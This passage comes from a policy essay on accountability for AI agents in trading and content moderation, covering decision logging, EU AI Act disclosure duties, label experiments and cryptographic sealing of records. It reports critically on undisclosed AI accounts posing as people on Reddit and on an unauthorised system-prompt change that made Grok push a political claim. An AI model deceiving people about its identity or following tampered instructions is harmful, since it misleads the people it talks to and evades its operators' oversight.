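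ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a general international standard, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Under it, organisations should keep event logs at least while a system is in use, but it does not prescribe a common format. By 2025 ISO and IEC had drafted a separate standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A common format would help a supervisor compare the agents of two firms, since otherwise the firms' logs may have different fields and define the same field differently.

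### What agent software records by default

Software for building agents usually produces logs, but Guda and colleagues found that these were not enough when they deployed agents to check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. One agent coordinated several others, which verified documents, fetched credit bureau data and looked up the lender's policies. The previous process handled around 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days for each. With the agents, about four in five cases finished on the same day.

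A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. The agent frameworks' logs were good enough for debugging, but no framework "natively produced a per-decision evidence record" that could support those reasons, so the team had to build additional software. The main problem was that the logged tool calls did not include the applicant's case number, so an auditor who started from a refused application could not reliably find the document lookups and policy checks behind the refusal.

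The team then required every tool call to carry the case number. Two other features of their published design would suit trading. The software makes one entry before a tool runs and another when the tool finishes, so a crash in between leaves an unmatched entry. The software also numbers the entries in each case, so a missing entry leaves a gap. The team recorded the messages between agents as well, because the result could depend on what one agent passed to another.

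They also put the design in mathematical form. For a case *c*, they define five conditions. Every event carries the case number (*C*₁), the agent used only tools that it was allowed to use (*C*₂), any policy it relied on was approved and in force (*C*₃), the AI model received only data from which personal details had been removed (*C*₄), and an auditor can reconstruct the whole basis of the decision (*C*₅). They then prove that an automatic check returns "complete" exactly when all five hold:

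complete(*c*) ⇔ *C*₁(*c*) ∧ *C*₂(*c*) ∧ *C*₃(*c*) ∧ *C*₄(*c*) ∧ *C*₅(*c*)

The proof adds less than it may seem, because the check tests much the same conditions that define the result. The proof also assumes that every tool call and use of the model passes through the logging software, that the log has all the necessary fields, and that nobody can alter it. Guda and colleagues say that calls which bypass the logging software are the main way the guarantee fails in practice. They also acknowledge that a complete record can describe a wrong decision.

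The finding about default logs rests on a single deployment in lending. The paper does not identify the frameworks the team used or how many there were. The lender's audit records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the account. The authors work for a consultancy and have published their own software for the problem, although they declare no competing interests. They also describe one failure inconsistently. The agents kept applying an outdated policy while a new version waited for a person to approve it, and the paper presents that approval step as both a cause of the failure and the remedy adopted afterward.

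The legal standard was also demanding, since no trading rule requires a bond buyer to give the seller its reasons. The study therefore can't show how often trading firms lack adequate records, but it gives firms good reason to check their logs before relying on them as evidence. A similar problem could easily arise at Robinhood, which connects its customers' agents through the Model Context Protocol, the same interface the lender's agents used to call their tools.

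### One decision record for the bond purchases

If the fund's agent started at 14:00 and spaced its orders evenly, it would send order 391 at exactly 14:12. The table gives an invented record for that order, with prices per 100 of face value. Since the fund is probably exempt from MiFID II, the last column shows what EU trading rules would require of a bank in the same position.

| Field | Entry for order 391 | Would a bank already have to record it? |
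|---|---|---|
| Operation and sponsor | Emergency purchase programme, order 391; the sponsor is the fund | In part: the trade report identifies the buyer |
| Time | Agent read its inputs at 14:11:58.9 and sent the order at 14:12:00.0 | Yes for the order; no express duty for the earlier step |
| Model version | Bond agent 3.2, last retrained on 28 March | In part: the algorithm's code and material changes to the software |
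| Instruction | "Buy while trading is disorderly. Stop when it returns to normal." | No express duty |
| Inputs | Price of 96.20, down 2.1% in 30 minutes; 14 news items and posts, including the false rumour; the agent's stored notes | No express duty |
| Tool calls | Price feed, news search, order system, in that sequence, with what each returned | Only the order |
| Limits in force | EUR 500,000 per order, EUR 500 million per day, no purchase above 96.50 | In part: the bank must set limits and describe them on request |
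| Human approval | Head of market operations approved the programme at 13:52; nobody approved this order | In part: the report of a completed trade names the person or algorithm mainly responsible |
| Action | Order to buy EUR 320,000 of face value at 96.20, filled in full | Yes |

The bank would already have the time and terms of the order, but not the instruction or the inputs, which the managers need most. If the agent placed 200 orders before the false rumour appeared among its inputs, the rumour did not start the buying. The managers can tell this from the times alone, without relying on the agent's account of its motives. To find out whether the rumour affected later orders, they could rerun the stored version without that post.

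The record has no field for the agent's reasons. AFM warns that text from a language model should not serve as evidence unless a person has reviewed it and can trace it to the source data. The fund could store the agent's explanation as another output, but storing it would not show that it is true. The fund should also save the input text as the model received it, since the author of a post may later edit or delete it.

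The fund needs its suppliers' help to fill in some fields, such as the version of an outside company's language model. AFM notes that firms may be unable to reconstruct decisions if their suppliers do not provide logs, version control or access to source data. Like ESMA, it wants firms to secure such access by contract.

The same record, with small changes, would suit the social platform. For each of the 2,100 posts, the platform would save the text its AI read, the model version, the rule the AI applied, any human approval and how much the AI reduced the post's reach. The platform could then check whether the AI had reduced the reach of posts that corrected the rumour as well as posts that repeated it.

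### Design choices and outdated fields

One objection is that the fields in the table describe only one type of system. They include a written instruction and a series of tool calls because the invented agent uses a language model. A neural network that only forecasts prices has neither. If the law required these fields, firms might choose systems that are easier to document over ones that trade more safely, and the list could be out of date within a few years. FMSB raised a similar problem with legal definitions of AI.

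The experience of Guda and colleagues partly supports the objection. To add the case number, they had to change the interface of every tool and retest each one. They concluded that firms have to design for auditability before they build their tools and can't add a logging layer later. A duty to keep decision records would therefore impose some design choices. But most professional firms have not yet let agents trade on their own, so complying would cost them less if the rule came before they built their systems. Retail brokers that already offer agents would have to rebuild more.

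Azzutti treats the problem as a trade-off between simple and detailed rules. Detailed rules match the risks better, but they are harder to interpret, and national supervisors may apply them differently. Azzutti suggests starting with guidance, then putting documentation duties into technical standards, and changing MiFID II itself only if that is not enough. Legislators could revise the standards more easily than the directive. The drawback is delay. The AI Act's logging duties have already slipped by 16 months, even though they were binding law with a fixed date.

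It would be better to define the duty by what an outsider must be able to establish: which version of the system acted, what information it used, what limits it was under and who authorized it. Technical standards could then set the fields that each type of system must record. A forecasting network's record would need its version number and price data, but no written instruction. The duty could apply to any algorithm that sets the price, timing or quantity of an order, the boundary EU law already uses for algorithmic trading. Legislators would not have to define AI, and a simple script would need only a short record.

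Broad duties allow firms to keep thin records. Article 12 of the AI Act has this weakness for most systems, and the German tagging rules showed that firms can interpret a requirement creatively. Supervisors could guard against this by choosing past orders at random and asking the firm to rerun the same model version on the saved inputs. A firm that had not saved the version or the inputs would fail this test, even if its log contained many fields.

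## The view that people affected should be told at the time

On this view, the people affected should be told at the time, even if supervisors can read the logs afterwards. The stabilisation fund could keep a perfect decision record and never tell the people who sold it bonds that the buyer was a public body's AI agent. The platform could do the same with the people who wrote the 2,100 posts.

### Choices that a later report cannot restore

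People who know of an influence can contest it, discount it or avoid it, but they have usually lost these options if they learn of it months later. Suppose an insurer sells bonds with a face value of EUR 1 million at 96.20, unaware that the buyer is a state fund, and receives EUR 962,000. If the price is back at 98.00 a week later, the insurer would have received EUR 18,000 more by waiting, which it might have done had it known who was buying. A report published six months later would explain the loss, but the insurer would already have sold the bonds.

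If the system mistakenly limits the reach of a post correcting the rumour, the post's author has even less time to benefit from being told. The panic lasts 40 minutes, and few people will want to read the correction afterwards.

The argument is weaker for opinions, because people can reconsider them. But a reader would first have to remember the message and work out how much it had influenced them. Telling sellers at the time may also lead them to wait, and the fund would then pay more or buy less. Central banks' experience is relevant to whether this would defeat the purpose of the purchases.

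### Two influences that nobody announced

People post opinions on the Reddit forum r/changemyview to hear arguments against them. The forum has 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025). Researchers from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written arguments there from November 2024 to March 2025, as Willison (2025) describes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments.

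Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a domestic violence shelter worker or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, some comments were also tailored to the person who started the discussion. A second AI model guessed that person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

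The researchers said they had reviewed every comment for harm and that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). They told the forum's moderators afterwards, and the moderators told the users in late April 2025. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but considered the risks minimal.

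A user persuaded by one of these comments in November was therefore wrong for about five months about who had written it. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the draft paper noted that users never raised concerns that AI might be writing the comments. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public, but the forum's users still learned of the experiment from the moderators.

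The late disclosure also affected people who had never encountered the bots. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people. It is less certain how persuasive the bots' comments were. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that they were three to six times more persuasive than humans, but that figure comes from the draft, which the researchers decided not to publish.

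In the other case, everyone knew they were talking to a machine. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one conversation that began with a question about a baseball player's statistics. On 16 May, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

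xAI did not disclose who had made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out. It had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February too. In response, it published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each alteration (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

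A label identifying Grok as an AI would not have helped here, because users needed to be told about the new instruction. They noticed the change only because the replies were so out of place. If it had affected only answers to questions about South African politics, it could have lasted much longer. Published prompts give some notice of such changes if they match the prompts in use, but they do not reveal changes that a company makes by retraining the model.

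### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads it, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Article 50(1) covers chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. One prominent notice is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice. A provider may leave the notice out if it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person that they are dealing with an AI.

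The Commission also expects an agent that deals with people to disclose whom it acts for. It counts AI bots on social networks among the systems covered, so accounts like those on r/changemyview would need a notice today unless an exemption applied. The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It is doubtful that this exemption would cover researchers who use a general commercial model, and research ethics and data protection rules apply either way.

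Article 50(2) makes providers of generative AI mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. Readers don't see this marking. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed only this part of Article 50, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August, whose providers have until 2 December 2026. Nobody has to go back and label content generated and published before August, as Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes. (Article 50(3) requires notice to people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.)

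Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to tell the audience when content is a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. Art and satire need only a less intrusive disclosure. A company that published a deepfake of an explosion near the Pentagon would have to label it. A person who posted it for non-professional reasons would not have to, and neither would a platform that only spread it.

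The same paragraph covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which the Commission takes to include economic and financial developments. One of the Commission's examples is an AI-altered corporate report for investors on a listed company's website. The deployer need not label the text if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must at least check the facts. The exception no longer applies if AI rewrites the text after the editor has signed off.

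Fines for breaking these rules can reach EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Article 50 mostly covers what an AI system writes, shows or says to people. The Commission says Article 50(1) does not cover recommender systems, which choose and order the items in a feed, because they do not interact directly with users. A separate duty to tell people about AI decisions that concern them applies only to high-risk systems, which do not include trading systems or ordinary feed ranking.

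### Platform, bot and labelling laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, comes closer to the platform in the example. Article 17 requires a service that hosts users' content to send a statement of reasons to a user whose post it removes or demotes, or whose account it suspends, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The duty has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024.

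The statement must identify the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers. It must also give the facts behind the decision, the law or term that the platform relied on, any use of automated means, and the ways to challenge the decision. The duty to provide a statement applies from the date of the restriction at the latest. The platform does not have to provide one to users who post deceptive commercial content in bulk, or to users whose contact details it lacks.

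Article 27, which covers ordinary ranking, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options users have to change those parameters. These explanations tell people how the feed generally works, but the article does not require platforms to notify users when they temporarily show less of a particular subject.

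California's bot law, in force since July 2019, covers a much narrower set of cases. It forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to influence a vote or encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services. Whoever runs the bot can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it is a bot. The Zurich comments were not meant to influence votes or sales, so a similar experiment would probably fall outside the law. The law might also not cover a bot that spread a rumour to make people sell bonds, because it is debatable whether bonds are goods or services.

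China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, place duties on AI companies, users and platforms. AI companies must add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the provider. Users who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, warn readers that the content is AI-generated. If the only evidence is a user's declaration or other traces, they must warn that the content may be AI-generated. An AI company may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the company must then keep logs for at least six months. The EU has no such general duty for platforms. The DSA lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video only as one of the measures that the largest platforms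 may take to reduce risks.

### A notice to one author

Suppose the platform in the example has a rule against false claims in emergencies. An author whose post repeated the rumour might receive this invented notice:

> At 14:16 today we reduced how often your post of 14:09 appears in other people's feeds. We have not deleted it. An automated system found the post and made this decision without human review. The post repeats a claim about the bond market that the finance ministry denied at 14:05. This breaks section 4.2 of our terms, on false information in emergencies. The reduction applies throughout the EU and ends at 14:00 tomorrow. You can complain to us free of charge within six months. You can also go to a certified dispute body or to court.

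Article 17 would require nearly all of this, because the platform demoted the post for breaking its terms. It does not expressly require the notice to state the exact time or the size of the reduction. It also sets no deadline in minutes, so a notice that arrived in the evening would comply even though the panic had ended hours before.

The result changes if the platform describes its act differently. If it lowers the weight of all unconfirmed financial news, without claiming that any post is illegal or against its terms, it can argue that Article 17 does not apply. A post's author then loses the same reach but receives no notice or reasons. A rule based on the effect would close this gap, for example by covering any deliberate cut in the reach of particular posts or subjects.

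The author may also want to know whether the fund asked for the reduction. If the fund had reported the post to the platform as illegal, the statement would have to mention that a report led to the decision, but it would name the fund only if strictly necessary. If an authority had ordered the platform to act against illegal content, a different article of the DSA would let the authority decide when the platform informs the author, so existing law already allows some delay.

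None of these rules entitles readers to be told that the platform has pushed down 2,100 posts. The platform could tell them in a single line above search results about the bond market.

### A notice to other traders

An equivalent notice to the market might be shorter:

> Since 14:00 an automated system acting for the stabilisation fund has been buying government bonds on this venue because trading is disorderly. The fund will announce when it stops and will publish the total amount bought by 18:00.

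The notice leaves out the agent's daily budget and price limit. A seller who knew the agent would pay up to 96.50 would have little reason to accept 96.20. The notice matters mainly because of who is buying and why. The insurer in the earlier example would want to know about a state fund's purchases just as much if a human trader had placed the orders.

EU market rules require no such notice. Trading venues publish the price, size and time of trades, sometimes after a delay, but not the names of the buyer and seller. The main reason is that others can exploit a trader whose intentions they know. If a pension fund had to announce that it was selling a large holding, other traders could sell first and push the price down. The law instead protects counterparties by banning misleading orders and false information, and by letting supervisors see who traded. Traders would also learn little from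 a notice that an algorithm had placed an order, since algorithms already place so many.

Market law does require some traders to reveal themselves. Investors with large short positions in a company's shares, meaning bets that the price will fall, must publish them by the following trading day. EU law even provides for a central bank to notify its counterparty before a trade made for policy purposes. By telling the counterparty that the transaction is exempt, the bank can keep the details out of the published data and so from the rest of the market. The invented fund could not use this exemption because it is a state body outside the central banking system.

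Under the AI Act, a seller's right to know that it is dealing with an AI depends on how the agent trades, although the seller's interest in knowing is the same either way. If the fund's agent negotiated a purchase by chat with a human bond dealer, the dealer would be entitled to learn that the agent was an AI and, on the Commission's reading, that it acted for the fund. If the agent sent the same order to an exchange, Article 50(1) would not apply, because the Commission excludes communications between machines that are not intended to reach a person.

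### What labels change

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people discount what they read when it carries an AI label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

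The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, a difference well within chance (95% confidence interval -1.73 to 1.96). Even at the low end of that interval, the label removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief cannot explain the result. But the label called the model an expert, which may have helped the messages, and a plainer label could work differently. The participants also had weak prior views on the policies, and the fieldwork was done in July 2024.

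In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. This label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a 5-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. Readers reached the label only after the article, whereas the Commission wants it at the start, where it might have more effect.

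The same pattern appears in conversations. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner told participants "This chatbot is AI, not human", which most presumably already knew, and it had no detectable effect.

A more specific banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. It lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and willingness to use it again by 0.15. But participants remained about as convinced that they were right and about as willing to make amends. A third banner, which also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being, had no greater effect on either that conviction or that willingness. The results do not quite rule out a useful effect. For the longest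 warning, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

Labels can also make people doubt true statements. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews research in which participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate even when they were correct, apparently because they assumed that no human had supervised the work. Article 50 may make that assumption more accurate, since publishers can omit the label from text that an editor has properly checked.

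In an experiment published in March 2026, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. They showed 433 people eight posts on health claims, half of them true, in the style of the Chinese network Weibo. The label, quoted in ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, warned readers in red that the post "was detected as being generated by AI". If the result holds for financial news, labelling the bond rumour as AI-generated could make it more believable. One experiment on health posts is too little to establish that, but it is a good reason to test labels before making them compulsory.

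*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier work that found that when only some items carry a credibility warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. Article 50 leaves plenty of AI content unlabelled, including private users' deepfakes, so readers could wrongly find that content more credible.

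*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in all, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. Operators who expect to lose trust have a motive not to disclose, which is an argument for making disclosure mandatory rather than voluntary.

These experiments undermine the claim that notice lets people discount an influence. They modestly support the claim that notice helps people avoid one, because specific warnings made participants less willing to return to the chatbot. They did not test whether notice helps people contest a decision, but an author who receives the notice at 14:20 can appeal even if it changes no one's beliefs. The case for notice is therefore stronger for demoted posts and bond sales than for persuasive text.

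### Notices that people ignore

One objection is that people stop reading notices when they see too many. The Commission acknowledges this problem, which it calls "banner blindness", and asks for disclosures proportionate to the setting. If the fund sent traders a message for each of its 1,300 orders, they would soon mute the messages. They would learn more from one announcement at 14:00 and another at the end. Robinhood sends a push notification for every trade, so customers whose agents trade often could stop reading those too.

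The platform could likewise send one notice to an author who had several posts demoted for the same reason. It would not notify anyone of ordinary changes in ranking, which happen every time a user opens the feed. These limits would keep the number of notices low, but the platform would have to decide which changes are ordinary, and it could avoid sending notices by calling more changes ordinary.

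Another objection is that a label reveals little about purpose. Someone who reads "This chatbot is AI" can't tell whose interests the system serves or what it has been told to do, as the Grok case shows. A useful notice would include the operator's name, the action, its aim and how to object. Both invented notices include most of this information, though the one to traders offers no way to object.

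The operator writes the notice, so the aim it states can be false. Neither the author nor the insurer could check the aim at 14:20. A supervisor could later use the decision record to see whether the agent's instruction at 14:12 matched the purpose the fund had announced at 14:00.

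## The view that the act should be announced and its contents sealed

Suppose a stabilisation fund announces at 14:00 that its AI agent is buying bonds. If the fund then keeps the agent's log private for a year, it could rewrite the log during that time. Publishing the whole log at 14:00 would remove that risk, but sellers would also learn that the agent will pay up to 96.50.

On this view, the notice should also state the fund's legal authority and the date the log will open. An overseer could read the log before then, and outsiders could later detect any change to it.

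The main argument for announcing the act but sealing its contents is that the two stay sensitive for different lengths of time. The agent's price limit is worth a lot to a seller at 14:05 and probably very little a year later. Knowing that the fund acted is useful straight away, because people can't challenge or count acts they have never heard of. Central banks already release some details of their operations after a delay, and some legislators receive confidential reports on emergency measures. Neither practice by itself stops someone from altering the record before its release.

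Lawyers often treat secrecy and accountability as a trade-off. A talk announced by Aarhus University (2022) contrasted this "balancing the harms" with cryptographic methods that might serve both aims better. The most detailed proposals for such methods come from research on police surveillance, where secrecy meant to be temporary often became permanent.

### Surveillance orders that stayed sealed

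Under the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, a judge can order a phone or internet company to hand over a customer's data, seal the order, and forbid the company to tell the customer. In *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (2017, first published in 2012), Smith, then a federal magistrate judge in Houston, accepted that some secrecy is necessary, since a suspect who hears of the order may flee or destroy evidence. But Smith objected that the secrecy lasts long after the investigation ends.

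The Houston courthouse issued 4,234 surveillance orders between 1995 and 2007, according to Techdirt's *How Certain Judges Let The Feds Hide Questionable Spying Activity*. Its magistrate judges sealed 3,886 of them "until further order of the court", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In 2008, 99.8% of those were still sealed. Even without bad faith, judges rarely issued the further order because they seldom had a reason to return to a closed case. Smith began to limit his own seals to 180 days, with extensions if the investigation was still running or there was another good reason.

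Houston was probably not unusual. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US courts, found that 15,177 magistrate judge cases filed in 2006 were still completely sealed in 2008. That was 16% of magistrate judge cases, compared with 0.2% of civil cases. The study left out any case with even a trace on the public record, so Smith made his own estimate of the number of sealed orders. In the online records of three districts, he found that sealed orders were 40% to 47% of magistrate cases. He applied the lowest share to the whole country and added the sealed cases missing from the online system, which gave more than 42,000 sealed orders in one year. Three districts out of 94 are a small sample, but the estimate for that one year exceeds the total of about 28,000 applications that the secret court for foreign intelligence surveillance had handled since 1979.

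People whom the police investigated but never charged did not learn that someone had read their emails, so they could not appeal. Companies had little reason to pay for an appeal, and police agencies avoided appeals that might set an unwelcome precedent. Higher courts therefore gave judges almost no guidance on what the law allowed. Outsiders had to sue to see sealed records, and Reilly's *Federal court issues win for public access* describes one unsealing effort that took nine years. A rule that let operators of AI systems seal records until someone decided to open them would probably have the same result.

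### How AUDIT works

Smith proposed attaching a public cover sheet to every sealed order, listing details such as the kind of data, the suspected crime and the length of the seal. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea into a cryptographic system called AUDIT. It relies on commitments, short published codes that are each tied to a secret record and let anyone later detect a change to it. Judges, police agencies and companies post these codes to a public append-only log, where they can add entries but nobody can remove or alter one unnoticed.

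Suppose the police want the emails from one account.

1. The judge approves the request and signs an order. The judge's computer calculates a commitment from the order and a random number, and posts it to the log with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police send the order to the email company. They post a commitment to their request, together with a proof that the request matches an order from a judge.
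3. The company checks the judge's signature and the code for the request, then hands over the data. It posts a commitment to its reply and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask for the order. The judge releases the text and the random number, and readers check them against the code. If the judge refuses, the log still shows that an order exists and that its date has passed.

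The designers trusted judges to follow this procedure but thought they might forget their seals, so the log has to show the expiry date. They assumed that police and companies might cheat. In 2016, US authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest for about a year. Under AUDIT, a forged order would have no matching log entry from a judge.

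The proofs in steps 2 and 3 are zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Let *H* be the calculation that produces a code. The judge commits to an email address *m*₁ with random number *r*₁, and the police commit to an address *m*₂ with random number *r*₂. The public sees only the codes *c*₁ and *c*₂. The police then prove that they know values for which

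*c*₁ = *H*(*m*₁, *r*₁), *c*₂ = *H*(*m*₂, *r*₂) and *m*₁ = *m*₂

Software turns these conditions into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that the police hold a solution. Readers learn that the two addresses match, but not what the address is. The police need *r*₁ to make the proof, so the judge includes it in the sealed order.

Even the link between a request and a particular order can reveal too much. In a district with little crime, a gang might notice that a local judge had just approved surveillance. The police can prove that their request matches one of 1,000 recent orders without showing which one, and a judge can sign an entry as an unnamed member of a group of courts. A stabilisation fund could not stay anonymous this way if it were the only one in its market.

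AUDIT also produces national statistics without collecting each judge's figures in one place. A judge who issued seven orders splits the number into 12 random-looking shares that combine to give seven, and sends one share to each of 12 appeals courts. Any 11 shares reveal nothing about the number. The appeals courts' computers then use the shares to calculate the total for all judges. Each judge's figure stays hidden as long as at least one of those computers remains secure.

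| Task | Result in Frankle and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|
| Adding up one figure from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| The same sum for 300 judges, without the appeals courts | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two records match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking for a match among 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |

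These times suggest that the method is fast enough for courts, which often take hours or days over each surveillance request. More complex statistics, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes in the larger tests. All the tests used randomly generated figures, and one computer played every judge, so they don't show how hard it would be to get hundreds of real courthouses to take part. The proofs covered texts of at most 1,232 bytes, or about 200 words. An agent's full decision record would be much longer, and proofs about longer texts take more time.

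The proofs also require a secure setup. The software creates its public keys from random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several public institutions create the keys together, which is safe if at least one of them behaves honestly.

MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reported that, in August 2018, the team was still exploring whether to build a prototype with federal judges. The performance results therefore show that the mathematics is fast enough, but not that judges would use it.

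### Secret rules and a gatekeeper

Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, propose a way for a government agency to prove that its secret records comply with rules that are also secret. Their system prevents anyone from back-dating a record and lets agencies delete records in a way they can still account for.

The stabilisation fund has a secret rule of this kind, since it told the agent not to pay more than 96.50. If the fund committed to that limit before 14:00, it could later prove that every purchase stayed within it without revealing the number. That would stop the fund from inventing a higher limit afterwards to excuse a bad purchase. But the public cannot judge from such a proof whether the rule was sensible, so somebody with oversight access still has to read the rule.

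*SAMPL* (Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2019) criticised AUDIT for relying on police agencies and companies to log honestly and report each other. An agency might forget to post an entry, and a company that noticed might stay quiet for fear of retaliation. SAMPL therefore requires every request and reply between them to pass through an independent body, the "Enforcer".

The Enforcer compares the account and dates in a request with those in the judge's order and blocks any request that exceeds the order. It checks the company's reply the same way. It sees a stand-in identity and encrypted emails, so it doesn't learn who the target is or what the emails contain. Panwar and colleagues suggest giving this job to a body like a US inspector general, which today usually investigates after the event.

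They also argue that AUDIT's proofs show that an agency knows what the order says, but not that it complied. This is a little unfair, because AUDIT can prove that the requested account is the one the judge approved. But it would need another type of proof to catch a request for the wrong dates.

SAMPL also stores the whole order, encrypted, on the log. The judge, the agency and the company all hold keys, so a judge who loses the file can still recover it. But a leaked key would let anyone read the order early, whereas a commitment contains no text to decrypt.

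In tests on four desktop computers, the Enforcer's main checks on a reply covering 30 people and 50 days of email took about 10 seconds. That would be fast enough for a police request, but the fund's agent sends an order every 1.8 seconds, so a gatekeeper for trading would have to make much simpler checks. SAMPL also can't stop an agency and a company from exchanging data without going through the Enforcer.

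### The bond purchases under seal

For the invented bond purchases, the fund would need only the simplest of these tools. When the agent stops at 14:40, the fund closes the file with its 1,300 decision records. A computer adds a long random number to the file and puts both through SHA-256, a public standard calculation that turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. The fund then publishes this invented announcement:

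> In Operation 7, between 14:00 and 14:40 on 12 April 2027, an automated system bought EUR 400 million of government bonds for the stabilisation fund under Article 9 of its statute, because trading was disorderly. The audit office has a copy of the full record. We will publish the record at 12:00 on 12 April 2028. The code of the record is 5b1e…c07a.

In symbols, the fund has published the code *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*), where *m* is the file and *r* is the random number. A year later it releases *m* and *r*. Anyone with a laptop can repeat the calculation, and if the result matches the announced code, the file has not changed since the announcement.

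The code hides the record because nobody knows how to run the calculation backwards. An outsider can only guess a record, calculate its code and compare the two codes. Guessing would be easy if the fund had committed only to its price limit, because there are only 1,001 possible prices between 90.00 and 100.00 in steps of 0.01. The random number prevents this. It has 256 binary digits, as in AUDIT, so an outsider who guessed the right price would still have to find the right one of about 10⁷⁷ random numbers.

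A changed record fails the check because even a tiny alteration produces a completely different code. SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. To cheat, the fund would need two different files with the same code. Nobody has published a practical way to find such a pair, and trial and error would take around ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second. An honest record will also fail the check if an archivist saves it in a newer format, so the fund must keep the original file untouched.

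The fund might want to open one entry early, for example if the insurer that sold at 96.20 sues. SAMPL uses a technique called a Merkle tree for this. The fund would give each of the 1,300 entries its own random number and code, then combine the codes in pairs repeatedly until one remained, which it would publish. To prove that order 391, the insurer's sale, belonged to the record, the fund would need only that entry, its random number and at most 11 other codes. The court could read that entry while the other 1,299 stayed sealed.

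The platform could seal its records in the same way. The people who wrote the 2,100 posts would still get their notices at the time, but the platform would seal the exact phrases and scores that its AI used to find the posts. Otherwise the next person to start a rumour could word it to avoid detection.

Twelve months is arbitrary. A few weeks might be enough if the fund changes its limits after every operation, but if it plans to reuse them, opening the record could expose them in the next panic.

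None of the EU and US rules described earlier, including the AI Act, requires an operator to publish a commitment to a sealed record. A fund could publish one voluntarily, since computing it is free and takes seconds.

### What a matching code cannot prove

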